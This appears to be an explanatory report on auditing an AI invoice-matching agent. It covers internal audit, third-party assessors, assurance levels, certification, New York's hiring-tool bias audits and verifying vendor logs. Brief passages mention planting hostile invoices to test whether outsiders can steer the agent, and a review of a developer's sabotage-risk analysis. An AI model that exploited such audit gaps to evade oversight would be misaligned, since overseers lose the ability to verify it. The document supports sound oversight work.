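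Suppose the agent handles 3,000 invoices in a month, flags 90 and passes 2,910. Reviewing the flagged invoices can reveal only false alarms. Anything the agent missed is among the 2,910, so the auditor picks 300 of those at random and repeats the matching by hand.

Even if all 300 sampled invoices are correct, the agent may still be making mistakes. If its error rate were 1%, which is about 29 wrongly passed invoices a month, the chance of drawing 300 correct ones would be roughly 0.99³⁰⁰, or 5%. The auditor can therefore say with about 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%. If three of the 300 are wrong, the best estimate is 1%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.2% to 2.9%, or about 6 to 84 invoices a month.

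Random samples are poor at catching rare fraud. If one invoice among the 2,910 has altered bank details, a sample of 300 has about a 10% chance of including it. To catch such changes, the auditor should compare the bank details on every payment with the supplier file as it stood before the period began. Quantities and prices are also simple enough for a short program to check in full, and the IIA encourages auditors to use software that tests everything instead of a sample. The program should take the goods receipts directly from the warehouse system, not through the agent's connector.

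The final report must rank the findings, give a conclusion on the controls, disclose any limits on the scope, and name who will fix each problem and by when. The limits are especially important here because the auditor has seen neither the model nor the vendor's servers, and therefore cannot conclude that the vendor's record of exceptions is accurate. Managers may dispute a finding and have their view recorded, but the auditor need not change the finding without a valid reason.

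Auditors must follow up to confirm that managers did what they promised. Three months later, the auditor extracts the tolerance history again and times another batch of exceptions. If the finance director promised a 2% tolerance by June and it is still 20% in September, the chief audit executive has to judge whether management has accepted more risk than the company tolerates. If so, the chief audit executive raises the matter with senior management and, if they don't resolve it, with the board. The auditor can go no further, because under the IIA's rules the chief audit executive is not responsible for resolving the risk.

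### When a vendor supplies the system

Since 15 September 2026, internal auditors auditing a supplier relationship have also had to apply the IIA's *Third-Party Topical Requirement* (2025). Topical requirements set a compulsory minimum for audits of particular subjects. The first, on cyber security, took effect in February 2026, according to Durrant and Wright in *Embedding the IIA Topical Requirement on cyber security*. The IIA's March slides, *IPPF Updates* (2026), listed others on subjects such as organisational resilience, bribery and fraud, but none on AI. For now, the topical requirements cover an AI agent bought from a supplier mainly through the third-party requirement.

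The IIA lists 17 points, four on governance, four on risk management and nine on controls. The auditor must consider whether each applies and record a reason for leaving any out. They cover how the company handles the vendor, from selection to the end of the contract. For the invoice agent, the auditor would look into matters such as these:

- Did anyone write down why the company needed the agent, and investigate the vendor before signing?
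- Does the company have a complete list of its suppliers, and has it ranked them by risk, including the subcontractors behind them? The company that provides the agent's underlying model may be one. If nobody at the manufacturer knows its name, the auditor has a finding.
- Does anyone check the reliability of what the vendor reports, such as the 99% accuracy in its brochure?
- Is there a plan for leaving, which covers a replacement, the return or destruction of data, and the vendor's access to company systems? Belo, the start-up that lost access to Claude without warning, could have used one.

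This list is useful but has a gap for AI. The manufacturer is supposed to re-evaluate the vendor's performance periodically and "whenever the agreement changes", but a vendor can replace the model behind its agent without changing the agreement. The manufacturer should also re-evaluate the vendor when the model changes.

The requirement also binds auditors, not vendors, so an auditor can report that a vendor refused to answer but needs a contractual right to make it answer. None of the 17 points calls for a test of what the AI system does, so a company could satisfy them all and still have an AI agent that pays duplicate invoices.

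The IIA has material specific to AI. IIA Belgium's *IIA AI Knowledge Center* (2026) announced in August that the institute had added practical support tools to its online guidance on AI. The IIA's *Letter to Hon. E. Solomon, Minister of AI and Digital Innovation* asks Canada for a directive on internal audit of AI in the federal departments that deploy it. The institute's members would get work from such a directive, but the letter is unusual because it addresses organisations that use AI rather than those that build it.

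### Lessons from companies that build AI

Most thinking about internal audit and advanced AI concerns the companies that develop it. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025), for example, covers developers of the most capable models. One reason for them to set up such a function is the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which requires signatories to assign responsibility for giving their boards assurance about how they manage systemic risk.

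They used professional audit standards, the theory of risk-based auditing and the literature on AI governance to set out and weigh the options for each design choice. They did not compare audit teams at work, so their ratings of "low", "medium" and "high" are informed judgements rather than measurements.

Auditors first set the scope of the audit, which can cover the model, the systems around it (such as access controls and monitoring), or the governance of the company. Audits of the model give the most direct evidence of danger, but they cost the most and go out of date fastest. Audits of governance are cheap and their findings last, but they may not reflect the technical facts. Gomez and colleagues cite the credit agency Equifax, which had written risk registers and incident policies before its 2017 data breach but still left known vulnerabilities unpatched. A user organisation can audit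 its own systems and governance in the same way, but it usually can't inspect the model's internals and has to judge the model by its results.

The company next chooses whether to employ all its auditors, keep a chief audit executive who brings in outside specialists, or outsource the function entirely. The table gives the ratings for AI developers (high is bad) and notes what would differ for the manufacturer.

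| Who does the audits | Doubts about independence | Gaps in expertise | Risk to secrets | Cost and rigidity | What changes for the manufacturer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own staff | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium | It has no AI researchers to recruit from, so the gap in expertise is wider |
| Own chief audit executive with outside specialists | Low | Low | Medium | Low | It may need the specialists for only a few days a year |
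| Outside firm | Low | Medium | High | Medium | Its prices and bank details need protection, but a leak would not put a dangerous model in the wrong hands |

Gomez and colleagues favour the middle option for AI developers, largely because it lets the company's own staff handle the most sensitive material. The manufacturer should probably choose it too, but its reason would be access to specialists' skills. Outsourcing is also less risky for the manufacturer than for an AI developer. The arrangement need not be permanent. The British bank Monzo outsourced its internal audit in 2018, later shared the work with an outside firm, and had brought most of it in-house by 2024.

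It is harder to decide how often to audit. Organisations typically audit high-risk areas once a year. Gomez and colleagues put the interval between major model releases at roughly 110 days, so an agent whose vendor adopted every new model would change about three times between annual audits. Quarterly audits would keep up, but they would take a lot of time from both the auditors and the people they audit. It would suit the manufacturer better to audit annually and add a "rapid assurance review", a narrower examination that takes six to eight weeks, whenever the vendor changes the model or something goes wrong.

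They also consider continuous auditing, in which software tests controls all the time. For AI developers this is expensive and technically demanding, but for three-way matching it could be as simple as running the auditor's short program every night. Accounts staff may then start to rely on the nightly results and stop checking for themselves. The program would then have become one of the company's own controls, and the internal auditors would be responsible for a control they are also supposed to audit.

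The last choice is access, which Gomez and colleagues divide into four kinds of information:

- Structural information, such as organisation charts and policies, shows how the company means to govern its AI.
- Procedural information, such as system documentation, shows whether the controls have a sensible design.
- Operational information comes from interviews, incident records and watching people work. It shows whether staff do what the procedures prescribe.
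- Technical information includes logs, test results and the model itself.

An AI developer has all four and must decide how much to risk showing its auditors. The manufacturer can give its auditors the first three for its own operations at little risk, but much of the fourth belongs to the vendor. The advice on lack of technical access applies to both companies. Auditors who cannot get that access should offer only limited assurance, a lower degree of confidence than the "reasonable" assurance of a full audit, and explain how the missing evidence affects their conclusions.

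### Should anyone believe the result?

Outsiders often trust internal audit less than external assurance. Gomez and colleagues cite surveys that found this, and report the complaint that a company relying only on internal auditors is "marking one's own homework". Internal audit reports also tend to stay inside the organisation. Under the IIA's rules, the chief audit executive must consult lawyers or senior managers, as required, before releasing a report externally. A customer or insurer may therefore hear that internal audit has reviewed the agent without learning what it found.

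How much it matters that an internal audit report is unpublished depends on who asked for the audit. If the board wants to know whether staff handle the agent properly, it can read the whole report, and secrecy may even help, because clerks are more likely to admit shortcuts that no customer will read about. If a customer asked, an unpublished report is of very little use to them. One remedy is to have an outsider review the internal work. The AI developer Anthropic did this when METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed its internal analysis of sabotage risk. According to Gomez and colleagues, METR relied mainly on Anthropic's answers to detailed questions and did not inspect most of the sensitive evidence directly. Such a review adds credibility, but it still depends on people answering honestly.

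Internal auditors may lack the skills to audit AI systems. In a survey of more than 370 senior internal audit leaders in North America, run by the IIA's research foundation and the audit-software company AuditBoard, only four in ten thought their functions were adequately prepared to detect or respond to fraud that uses AI (IIA, 2026). The survey recorded their opinions and did not test their readiness, and spotting an AI-generated fake invoice is a different skill from auditing an AI agent. The result is still discouraging, because an auditor of the invoice agent needs both skills. The IIA forbids auditors to take on work unless they have or can obtain the necessary competence, which in practice means hiring help for the technical parts.

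A weak board is harder to fix, because the auditors' independence from managers depends on it. Where a company has no governing body above its managers, the IIA lets the head of the organisation count as the board. If the owner of a family firm bought the invoice agent and is proud of it, the internal auditor may have to report its failures to someone who does not want to hear about them. The chief audit executive must document any such limit on independence, but documenting it does not remove it.

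The case for internal audit is that internal auditors have access, local knowledge and continuity that outsiders rarely have. An internal auditor can watch staff clear exceptions on an ordinary day, knows that the warehouse books its receipts late at the end of each month, and will still be there in September to check whether the tolerance has changed. An outside assessor typically sees the company for a few weeks, with notice. For faults in how the manufacturer uses the agent, these advantages probably outweigh the doubts about internal audit, provided the board is willing to act. They matter much less when the fault is inside the vendor's product, because the internal auditor is also an outsider to the vendor.

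### Organisations without an internal audit function

Many organisations have no internal auditors, and the IIA acknowledges that not every organisation has to have them. A firm of 40 people is unlikely to hire one for the sake of an invoice agent. It can still get much of the benefit if it meets a few conditions:

- Somebody who neither chose the agent nor runs it must commission the review and receive the report. This could be a non-executive director, a trustee or a co-owner. If there is no such person, the firm should hire an outside assessor instead.
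- The reviewer needs a written mandate. One page is enough, if it covers what the reviewer may examine, whom they may question and to whom they report, and if the person who receives the report has signed it.
- The reviewer must not have been responsible for accounts payable or the agent in the past 12 months, and must not earn a bonus from the agent's savings.
- The reviewer must be able to match invoices by hand and extract records without help from accounts. A specialist can come in for a day or two to plant hostile invoices.
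- The notes must be good enough for another competent person to repeat the work and reach the same result.
- Each finding needs an owner and a date, and the reviewer must come back to check.

A bookkeeper from another part of the business could do this, or a retired accountant on a day rate. Small firms could also borrow the IIA's rule for outside reviews of audit functions. Three firms that use similar agents could each review the next one's, so that no two firms review each other, as they would if only two swapped.

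The firm should not describe the result as an internal audit that conforms to the IIA's standards. The IIA treats an unsupported claim of conformance as discreditable behaviour, and even a real one-person audit function needs outside help to check the quality of its work. "A review by someone independent of accounts, who reported to the owners" is more modest and gives a customer a better idea of what happened.

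## Audit by a third-party assessor

A third-party assessor, whom the manufacturer does not employ, can provide a conclusion for customers and insurers who would discount an internal audit. How useful that conclusion is depends on the assessor's trade, because a certification body, an accountancy firm and a security tester might all agree to "audit the invoice agent" but would each examine something different.

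### Five kinds of assessor

| Assessor | What it examines | Criteria | What a favourable conclusion means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certification body | The organisation's system for managing AI | A published standard such as ISO/IEC 42001 | The required processes exist and operate, within the certificate's scope |
| Accountancy firm | A written claim by management, or a set of controls | Criteria that the report names | The claim is fair, or the auditor found no sign that it isn't |
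| Technical evaluator | How a model or product behaves under test | Thresholds set beforehand, if anybody set any | The tested version did not fail these tests |
| Auditor required by statute | Whatever the law lists | The law and its detailed rules | The organisation has had the audit it needs and, under some laws, complies |
| Public audit office | Government bodies, including their own AI and their enforcement of AI laws | Law, policy and good administration | The office found no serious fault in what it examined |

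A mid-sized manufacturer will mostly deal with the first three. Of these, the technical evaluator is most likely to find out whether the agent catches what it should and whether an outsider can steer it. But specialists are scarce. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) estimates that only a few hundred people work full time on safety evaluations of the most advanced AI, mostly in non-profits and government institutes. An ordinary security-testing firm is a more realistic choice for planting hostile invoices.

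Some laws require audits. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) explains that the EU's Digital Services Act, for instance, obliges very large online platforms to undergo audits of their compliance. Public audit offices, such as the New York State Comptroller's office, work for the public, and companies cannot hire them. According to City & State (2026), the Comptroller's office published an audit in August noting that New York City relies on its agencies to report their own AI tools. A year earlier, the office had found that the state lacked an effective AI governance framework for its own agencies.

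Most other assessors sell their services, so they may have a financial interest in the policies they recommend. NTIA's *Facilitate internal and independent evaluations* records that the accountancy firm PwC told the US government that companies should have to disclose any third-party assurance or say that they had none. This requirement may be a good idea, but it would also bring PwC a lot of business.

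### Reasonable and limited assurance

Accountants offer two levels of assurance. For reasonable assurance, the auditor gathers enough evidence to reduce the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level and then gives a positive opinion, such as "In our opinion, staff reviewed all exceptions above the 2% tolerance, in all material respects." For limited assurance, the auditor does less work, mainly asking questions and looking for figures that seem unusual, and then gives a negative conclusion, such as "Nothing has come to our attention that suggests staff failed to review exceptions above the 2% tolerance."

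The value of a negatively worded conclusion depends heavily on how hard the auditor looked, though a hurried reader may take it as confirmation that nothing is wrong. Suppose staff skip one exception in 20. An auditor who interviews the head of accounts and compares monthly totals will probably not notice, while one who tests 60 randomly chosen exceptions has about a 95% chance of finding at least one that staff skipped. Even reasonable assurance therefore leaves some risk of error, and it costs considerably more than limited assurance.

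AI evaluators use similar words for different things. Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels" for audits of the companies that build the most capable AI. At the lowest level, which they call "limited assurance", the auditor spends a few weeks on one system, relies heavily on what the company says and cannot detect intentional concealment. They concede that such work would not count as an audit under some standards in other fields. At the second level, auditors spend months gathering direct evidence and can find gaps between policy and practice in the areas they examine. The top two levels should expose most deliberate deception, but the auditing methods for them were not ready in January 2026.

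They estimate that the lowest level costs $300,000 to $600,000, the second $1 million or more, and the top two several million a year, though they call these figures very uncertain. An audit of one company's invoice agent should cost far less. Anyone who sees "limited assurance" on an AI report should check whether the phrase is defined by an accountancy standard or by the evaluator.

### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

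Companies that develop, sell or use AI can be certified under ISO/IEC 42001, the management standard for AI. The certifier checks whether the company has an AI policy, assigns responsibilities, assesses risks and impacts, audits itself and corrects the problems it finds. The certificate applies to a stated scope, which might be a single product line or office. It normally runs for three years, with a shorter surveillance audit at least once a year.

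The certificate does not cover the performance of any AI system. The standard sets no maximum error rate for matching invoices, so a certified vendor could sell an agent that misses one duplicate in ten. The vendor should have a process for noticing and fixing this, which is useful to a buyer, but the board still doesn't know how many duplicates the agent misses. A certificate held by the manufacturer itself is better evidence of whether the manufacturer handles the agent properly. In either case, the reader should ask for the exact scope and the statement of applicability, which lists the controls the certified company has adopted and justifies leaving out the others.

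ISO/IEC 42006:2025, the standard for certifiers, adds AI-specific requirements to ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for bodies that certify management systems. ISO/IEC 17021-1 contains the core rules on impartiality. A certifier may not sell advice on setting up management systems. If it has carried out a client's internal audits, it should wait at least two years before certifying the system it audited. An individual who advised the client should also wait at least two years before auditing it. ISO/IEC 17021-1 recognises the client's fee as a potential threat to impartiality, but the client still pays it.

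Accreditation bodies check the certifiers. The British one, UKAS, has been developing accreditation for bodies that certify against ISO/IEC 42001. Anyone can issue a certificate, so a buyer should ask whether an accreditation body has approved the certifier for ISO/IEC 42001 specifically.

### What the engagement terms should contain

An outside assessor's mandate is its contract, and it must rely on the client's goodwill for any right that the contract leaves out.

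The contract should name the system, its version, the period and the criteria, and let the assessor widen the scope if the findings call for it. Brundage and colleagues warn that narrow scopes allow organisations to meet their commitments in form but not in substance. For example, if the finance director limits the audit to invoices with a purchase order, the assessor will not see the urgent payments that the accounts department makes without one, where fraud is easier.

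Keeping the version fixed during an audit is hard. Providers have switched evaluators to weaker models without notice when their servers were overloaded, and have updated models during an evaluation, which invalidated the earlier results. The manufacturer should ask the vendor to keep the version unchanged during the audit or to report any change. The Center for Democracy and Technology (2025), an American digital-rights organisation, wants assessors to disclose the version they examined, their methods and their assumptions.

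The manufacturer can promise access to its own invoices, settings and staff, and to whatever the vendor's contract allows. The assessor must be free to report any refusal. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw adverse inferences when a company withholds access without adequate justification. Otherwise, a company with something to hide would be better off refusing access than failing the audit.

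As in an internal audit, managers may comment on a draft, but the assessor must decide the final wording. The fee must not depend on the result. Another sensible rule would forbid the manufacturer to cancel the engagement after seeing the draft.

The last item is publication. Brundage and colleagues would give the board the full report and outsiders a summary that the auditor confirms is fair. AI developers fall well short of this. They negotiate confidential contracts with evaluators one by one, and sometimes nobody names the evaluator. The manufacturer could do better by committing, in a single sentence, to give the summary to any customer who asks, whatever the conclusion.

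### The auditee chooses and pays

Even under good terms, the assessor has a reason to be lenient, because the manufacturer picks the firm, pays it and decides whether to hire it again. Even if nobody asks for a favourable report, a firm that wants the renewal can give borderline findings the benefit of the doubt, since a reputation for strictness may lose it future work.

Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* points out that small assessors are especially at risk of becoming dependent on the companies whose products they evaluate. In other fields, a client counts as a threat to independence when it provides 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees. An assessor that charged one developer $450,000, the midpoint of the estimate for the lowest assurance level, would need $3 million in total annual fees to keep that client at 15%, and $4.5 million to keep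 it at 10%. Brundage and colleagues accept that frontier AI may need a higher threshold because there are so few companies to audit.

Several remedies for auditors' conflicts of interest have been proposed, and each has problems. One is to disclose auditors' affiliations and financial stakes in public registers. This is cheap and would help a careful reader, but a conflict of interest can still influence an audit after it has been disclosed.

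Standard terms of engagement would guarantee every auditor the same minimum access and independence, so a company could not choose an auditor who asks for less. The terms might also lock in immature methods, so Brundage and colleagues want auditors to keep control over how they test. A company could still choose a more lenient auditor, even if every firm had signed the same contract.

Cooling-off periods would apply to people who move between auditors and AI companies, in either direction. However, few people have the skills to do these audits, and many of them have recently worked for a developer or own shares in one. As a compromise, a recent employee could work on an audit as a subcontractor with a narrow technical task, but could not lead it. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that the lead auditor could then lead in name only while the subcontractor does the real work. They suggest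 that lead auditors sign their findings, which has improved results in financial auditing.

All these measures leave the auditee paying. To change that, the money could come from somebody else:

- Insurers want to know the real risk, because they pay for the losses. They care mainly about losses they cover, however, and a small supplier whose correct invoice waits six weeks for payment is unlikely to be one.
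- A regulator could run a funding pool and assign the auditors. It would need legal powers, a budget and enough expertise to choose well.
- Customers could pay. If a vendor has 500 customers, though, each has a reason to wait for the other 499 to commission the audit.
- An industry levy would spread the cost, but a body that the industry controls might hand the money to undemanding auditors.

Brundage and colleagues see particular merit in having insurers or regulators pay for audits, but they do not recommend any one model because there is little evidence on how well the alternatives work. They wanted progress towards an alternative by the end of 2026. They also want an "auditor of auditors" that could revoke accreditation, similar to the board the United States created to oversee company auditors after the Enron scandal. Such a body would take time to set up. Because the industry could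 capture it, they would give outsiders significant representation on its board.

Several people who wrote the paper have a commercial stake in its advice. They include staff from METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which evaluate AI systems, and from the AI Underwriting Company, which would benefit if insurers took charge of audits.

The manufacturer can reduce the problem without waiting for any of this. Its board, rather than the finance director, should choose the audit firm and appoint it for a fixed term of perhaps three years, so that the manufacturer cannot drop it after one harsh report.

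### New York City's compulsory audits

New York City's Local Law 144 is the most informative test of outside audits for AI in use. It took effect in July 2023 and covers tools that score, rank or classify candidates for jobs and promotions. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year and the employer has posted a summary of the results on its website. The employer must also give candidates at least ten business days' notice.

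Under the New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), an independent auditor must be capable of "objective and impartial judgment". The rule excludes auditors who:

- have helped to use, develop or distribute the tool,
- have an employment relationship, during the audit, with an employer that uses or wants to use the tool or with its vendor, or
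- have a direct financial interest, or a material indirect one, in such an employer or vendor during the audit.

None of these mentions the audit fee. The employer may choose the auditor, pay for the work and hire the same firm every year. In one of the agency's examples, the employer asks the vendor for an audit, and the vendor supplies the evidence about its own product by giving an auditor data from several employers.

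**The calculation.** The auditor works out the selection rate for each sex and each racial or ethnic group, and for combinations of the two. The impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most selected group. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, give a simple example:

| Group | Applicants | Advanced by the tool | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
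|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 100 | 50 | 50% | 50/50 = 1.00 |
| Women | 100 | 40 | 40% | 40/50 = 0.80 |

US enforcement agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. Local Law 144 does not adopt this rule of thumb, known as the "four-fifths rule", or any other threshold. In the agency's example of a tool that scores "culture fit", four of the seven racial and ethnic groups have ratios below 0.8, the lowest being 0.58. An employer with those results would satisfy Local Law 144 by publishing them, although other discrimination laws would still apply.

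Missing data can change the impact ratio. Suppose another 20 applicants in the example did not state their sex. Gerchick and colleagues calculate the highest and lowest possible ratios by assigning all such applicants to one group. If all 20 were women and the tool rejected them, the women's selection rate would be 40/120, or 33%, and the impact ratio 0.67. If the tool advanced all 20, the rate would be 60/120, or 50%, and the ratio 1.00. The published ratio is 0.80, but the true ratio could be anywhere between 0.67 and 1.00.

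For tools that give scores, the auditor instead counts how many people in each group score above the median of the whole sample. This can hide a large difference among the highest scorers. If 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, the ratio is 1.00. But if the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers and 16 of them are men, the ratio for interviews is 0.25.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. An outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer broke the law, because employers decide for themselves whether it applies to them. The researchers call this "null compliance". The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion or lets it overrule other conclusions, so two employers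 can use the same software and have different disclosure duties.

Gerchick and colleagues searched for longer and found 116 audits in 44 reports, published between July 2023 and early November 2024. The reports covered about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, while an industry survey had found that more than 98% of these companies use software to track applicants. Not all such software falls under the law, but the gap is still large. Employers also have a reason not to publish. The maximum fine is $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for a single violation, while publishing an audit with unfavorable results could lead to a discrimination case that costs much more.

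Of the 116 audits, 53% included at least one ratio below 0.8. *Null Compliance* had earlier found that nearly all ratios were above 0.8. Both findings can be true because an audit report contains many ratios, about 30 on average in the earlier sample, and a single low ratio puts an audit among the 53%.

The audits varied in quality. In 83% of them, the sex or race of some applicants was missing, and in several it was missing for a large majority. Where the amount of missing data was known, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8 in the worst case, which is unlikely, and 28% under a milder assumption. Some auditors had no real data and randomly generated the applicants' scores, so their results were unrelated to the tool. Another auditor declared that tools had "passed" even when demographic data was missing for the vast majority of applicants, and the researchers found no published audit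 in which that firm had failed a tool.

The rules are partly to blame. As *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out, they largely let auditors decide how to get access, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) proposes that auditors examine a company's governance and risk assessment before calculating any ratios. This would probably produce better audits, though the paper's authors publish Local Law 144 audits themselves and would have more auditing work to sell. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025), Galdon Clavell and González Sendino also report problems with data and metrics. They work for Eticas.ai, which built software for complying with the law.

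The agency responsible for New York City's AI hiring law relied on complaints to enforce it. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the State Comptroller's December 2025 audit, which judged this enforcement "ineffective". The Comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline, and 75% never reached the agency. The agency had found one problem in 32 published bias audits, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same set. The agency had also not followed its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. It has since agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

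The law firm DLA Piper encourages employers to get legal advice on their existing audits, which is a service it sells. WilmerHale, another law firm, tells clients in *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) to expect more aggressive enforcement from the agency, but this warning is about the agency's work in general.

The law has given researchers public data on hiring tools that they would not otherwise have had, but its results have not shown whether compulsory audits reduce discrimination. It is a poor model for the manufacturer's board because, although the formula is precise, employers decide whether they need an audit, often depend on the vendor for the data and do not have to act on the result. An audit of the invoice agent with the same design would produce a table of match rates that looked sound, but the price tolerance would stay at 20%.

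### A framework for examining process and results

*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) presents a broader method. It reserves "audit" for a check of results, usually after a system goes live, and uses "assurance" for work that also covers how people built and run the system. It defines a "third party" as anyone outside the team that designs, develops and deploys the system. This definition is looser than the one used here and would include the manufacturer's internal auditors.

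The assessor first identifies the people in six roles, from the leaders who wanted the system to the people it affects, and interviews them about each stage of its life. The assessor also collects data, code, models and documents. A scoring grid then rates both the process and the outcome at each stage as lagging, basic, intermediate or industry-leading. Finally the whole system gets one of four grades:

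1. The assessor did not have enough access to judge.
2. Access was adequate, but the system falls short of baseline expectations.
3. The system meets the baseline, without evidence that it meets best practice.
4. The system meets best practice.

Giving inadequate access a grade of its own is a good idea, because a company cannot turn a refusal into silence.

Kim and colleagues tried the framework on two systems. The first was a tool for tagging business documents at a large private firm, where they interviewed four employees. The firm had pushed the project through to show that it was doing something with AI. One designer described it as "building something that no one was asking for", and the firm had already abandoned it. The second was a tool to help a public agency allocate housing assistance, which was still in testing. They interviewed seven people, including a user who wanted to know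 how the model affected people seeking housing but could not find out. Three successive teams had worked on the tool, so some knowledge was lost when people left.

A test of accuracy would have missed most of these useful findings. But the researchers did not collect data, performance results or documents in either trial, so they tested only the half of their framework that deals with process. They also talked to six practitioners, found through their own contacts and referrals. The six were mostly positive, though one, a lawyer at a large car company, could not imagine any organisation they had worked with submitting to third-party assurance. Others thought the stages would need changing for companies that use another firm's model, as the manufacturer does. Some of the funding came through a university centre sponsored by PwC, which would be well placed to sell this kind of assurance.

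### Who is qualified to assess?

In a public comment on New York City's proposed rules, someone signing as Chris suggested that auditors should be regulated too (New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)*). The final rule defines an auditor's independence but requires no training, licence or experience. The White House accord of 29 September 2026 calls for outside assessment of AI developers but defines neither the assessors' qualifications nor their independence.

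The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, published two weeks before the accord, warns that badly designed assessment could overlook the most consequential risks, neglect the harms that most affect people, or protect AI companies more than the public. It cites New York's law as an example that appears too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. In 2025 the Center had asked for assessments to start from defined goals, with independence and detail suited to those goals. A specific question is more likely to lead to action, but it should not replace broader inquiry.

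Britain has a plan to turn AI assurance into a profession. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), which dates from the previous government, counts 524 companies in the British market and puts its 2024 value at £1.01 billion. It forecasts a market of £18.8 billion by 2035 if barriers to AI adoption fall. Independent third-party firms make up a relatively small part of this market.

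The department considered three ways to raise quality: certifying or registering individual assessors, certifying assurance processes, and accrediting firms. It chose to start with individuals and treats the other two as longer-term goals, according to Burges Salmon's *Trusted third party AI assurance*. This order makes sense while methods are still changing, since a certified process could soon be out of date. However, it does little to address assessors' dependence on client fees, because better qualifications don't change who pays them.

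A consortium is now working on a voluntary code of ethics, a skills framework and a study of what information assessors need access to, according to BCS's *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI*. BCS's *AI assurance* leaves open whether assessors will need certification or only registration. BCS is a professional body for computing and a founding member of the consortium, so it could gain members from a new profession. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025) found the field fragmented and its efforts largely ad hoc.

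Until a recognised qualification exists, the manufacturer has to vet assessors itself. It should ask each firm who will do the work, which similar systems those people have tested and how much of the firm's income comes from its largest client. It should also ask to see a redacted report in which the firm reached an adverse conclusion.

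## Verification of the vendor's logs

Any internal or external auditor of the invoice agent will ask for its log. The manufacturer could also treat a check of the log as the whole audit. This costs less than hiring an outside assessor, can cover every invoice and needs no access to the model. The weakness is that the vendor writes the log, stores it and decides how much of it customers can see.

### What the log should contain

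Sixteen of the controls in the Cloud Security Alliance's guidelines for AI customers cover logging and monitoring. For every input, the log should show who sent it, when, from where and through which product feature. For every output, it should show the time, the user, the model version and a confidence score. The log should also keep outputs that a filter or a person rejected or changed, and record failures as well as successes.

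An agent's log also needs to include tool calls, which are the agent's requests to other software, such as a purchase order lookup, and their results. Without these, nobody can reconstruct which figures the agent compared when it approved an invoice. The log should also record administrators' actions, including changes to the price tolerance, new users, deletions and any access to the log itself.

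The vendor may record all this and still let customers export only part of it. Before relying on an export, the manufacturer should get answers to a few questions from the vendor's current documentation or, failing that, from the vendor's staff:

- Does the export include content, or only metadata such as the time, the user and the type of event? With metadata alone, an auditor can count the agent's decisions but cannot repeat them.
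- How far back does it go, and can the customer ask for longer retention? The Alliance's guidelines call for both the information and the option.
- Is there a limit on the number of rows, and does a warning appear when an export reaches it?
- Does it cover what the vendor's own staff did, such as opening the manufacturer's data or editing a setting?
- Does it give the exact model version, or only the name of the product?

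Privacy controls can hide evidence that an auditor needs. The Alliance wants customers to be able to scrub sensitive data from logs or tokenise it, which means replacing each value with a stand-in. If a filter turns every bank account number into asterisks, the auditor cannot see that a supplier's account changed in May. The manufacturer should therefore ask for tokenisation that always gives the same account the same token, so that the auditor can see the change without seeing the number.

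### Checking the log against other records

The auditor first lists the events the log should contain. This list should come from the company's procedures, before anyone opens the log, because a list based on the log would leave out any events missing from it. In a month with 3,000 invoices, the agent should read 3,000 documents, look up 3,000 orders and 3,000 goods receipts, and make 3,000 decisions. If 90 of those decisions are exceptions, a person should clear each one. The log should therefore contain 12,090 events, plus any changes to settings.

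Next, the auditor personally exports the log and notes the time, the filters and the number of rows. A file with exactly 10,000 rows when the auditor expected about 12,090 was probably cut off by an export limit.

Each type of event then needs a record from somewhere else to compare it with, preferably one that the vendor cannot change.

| Event in the vendor's log | Record to compare it with | What a mismatch may mean |
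|---|---|---|
| Agent reads an invoice | The mailbox or portal where invoices arrive | The agent skipped an invoice, or read one that never arrived |
| Agent looks up an order or a receipt | The network gateway's record of requests | Somebody used the agent's access without leaving a log entry |
| Agent passes an invoice | The bank's record of payments | Money left without a match, or a passed invoice went unpaid |
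| A person clears an exception | Sign-ins in the company's identity system | Someone cleared it in the name of an absent colleague |
| Price tolerance changes | Approved change requests | Nobody authorised the new setting |
| Model version changes | The vendor's release notes | The vendor's two records disagree, but the manufacturer has none of its own |

Ghanem and Al-Bander suggest a similar check before the audit itself. They would compare the list of an agent's identities and tools with the identity system, the store of passwords and keys, and the gateway's settings to reveal undeclared connections.

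An auditor has to compare the log with the mailbox in both directions. Suppose the mailbox received 3,000 invoices in June and the log has 2,994 entries for reading an invoice. The totals differ by only six, but an item-by-item comparison finds 14 invoices without an entry and eight entries without an invoice. Looking up each invoice in the log tests whether the log is complete, and looking up each entry in the mailbox tests whether the entry is real. An auditor who did only the second check would not find the 14 unlogged invoices.

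Some mismatches are caused by time zones. If the manufacturer is in Germany and the vendor's clock runs on Coordinated Universal Time, an invoice that arrived at half past midnight on 1 June will be in the log for 31 May. Suppliers' systems often send batches at the turn of the month, so this could account for nine of the 14 mismatches, leaving five to explain. The Alliance has auditors confirm that the customer's clocks agree with the vendor's.

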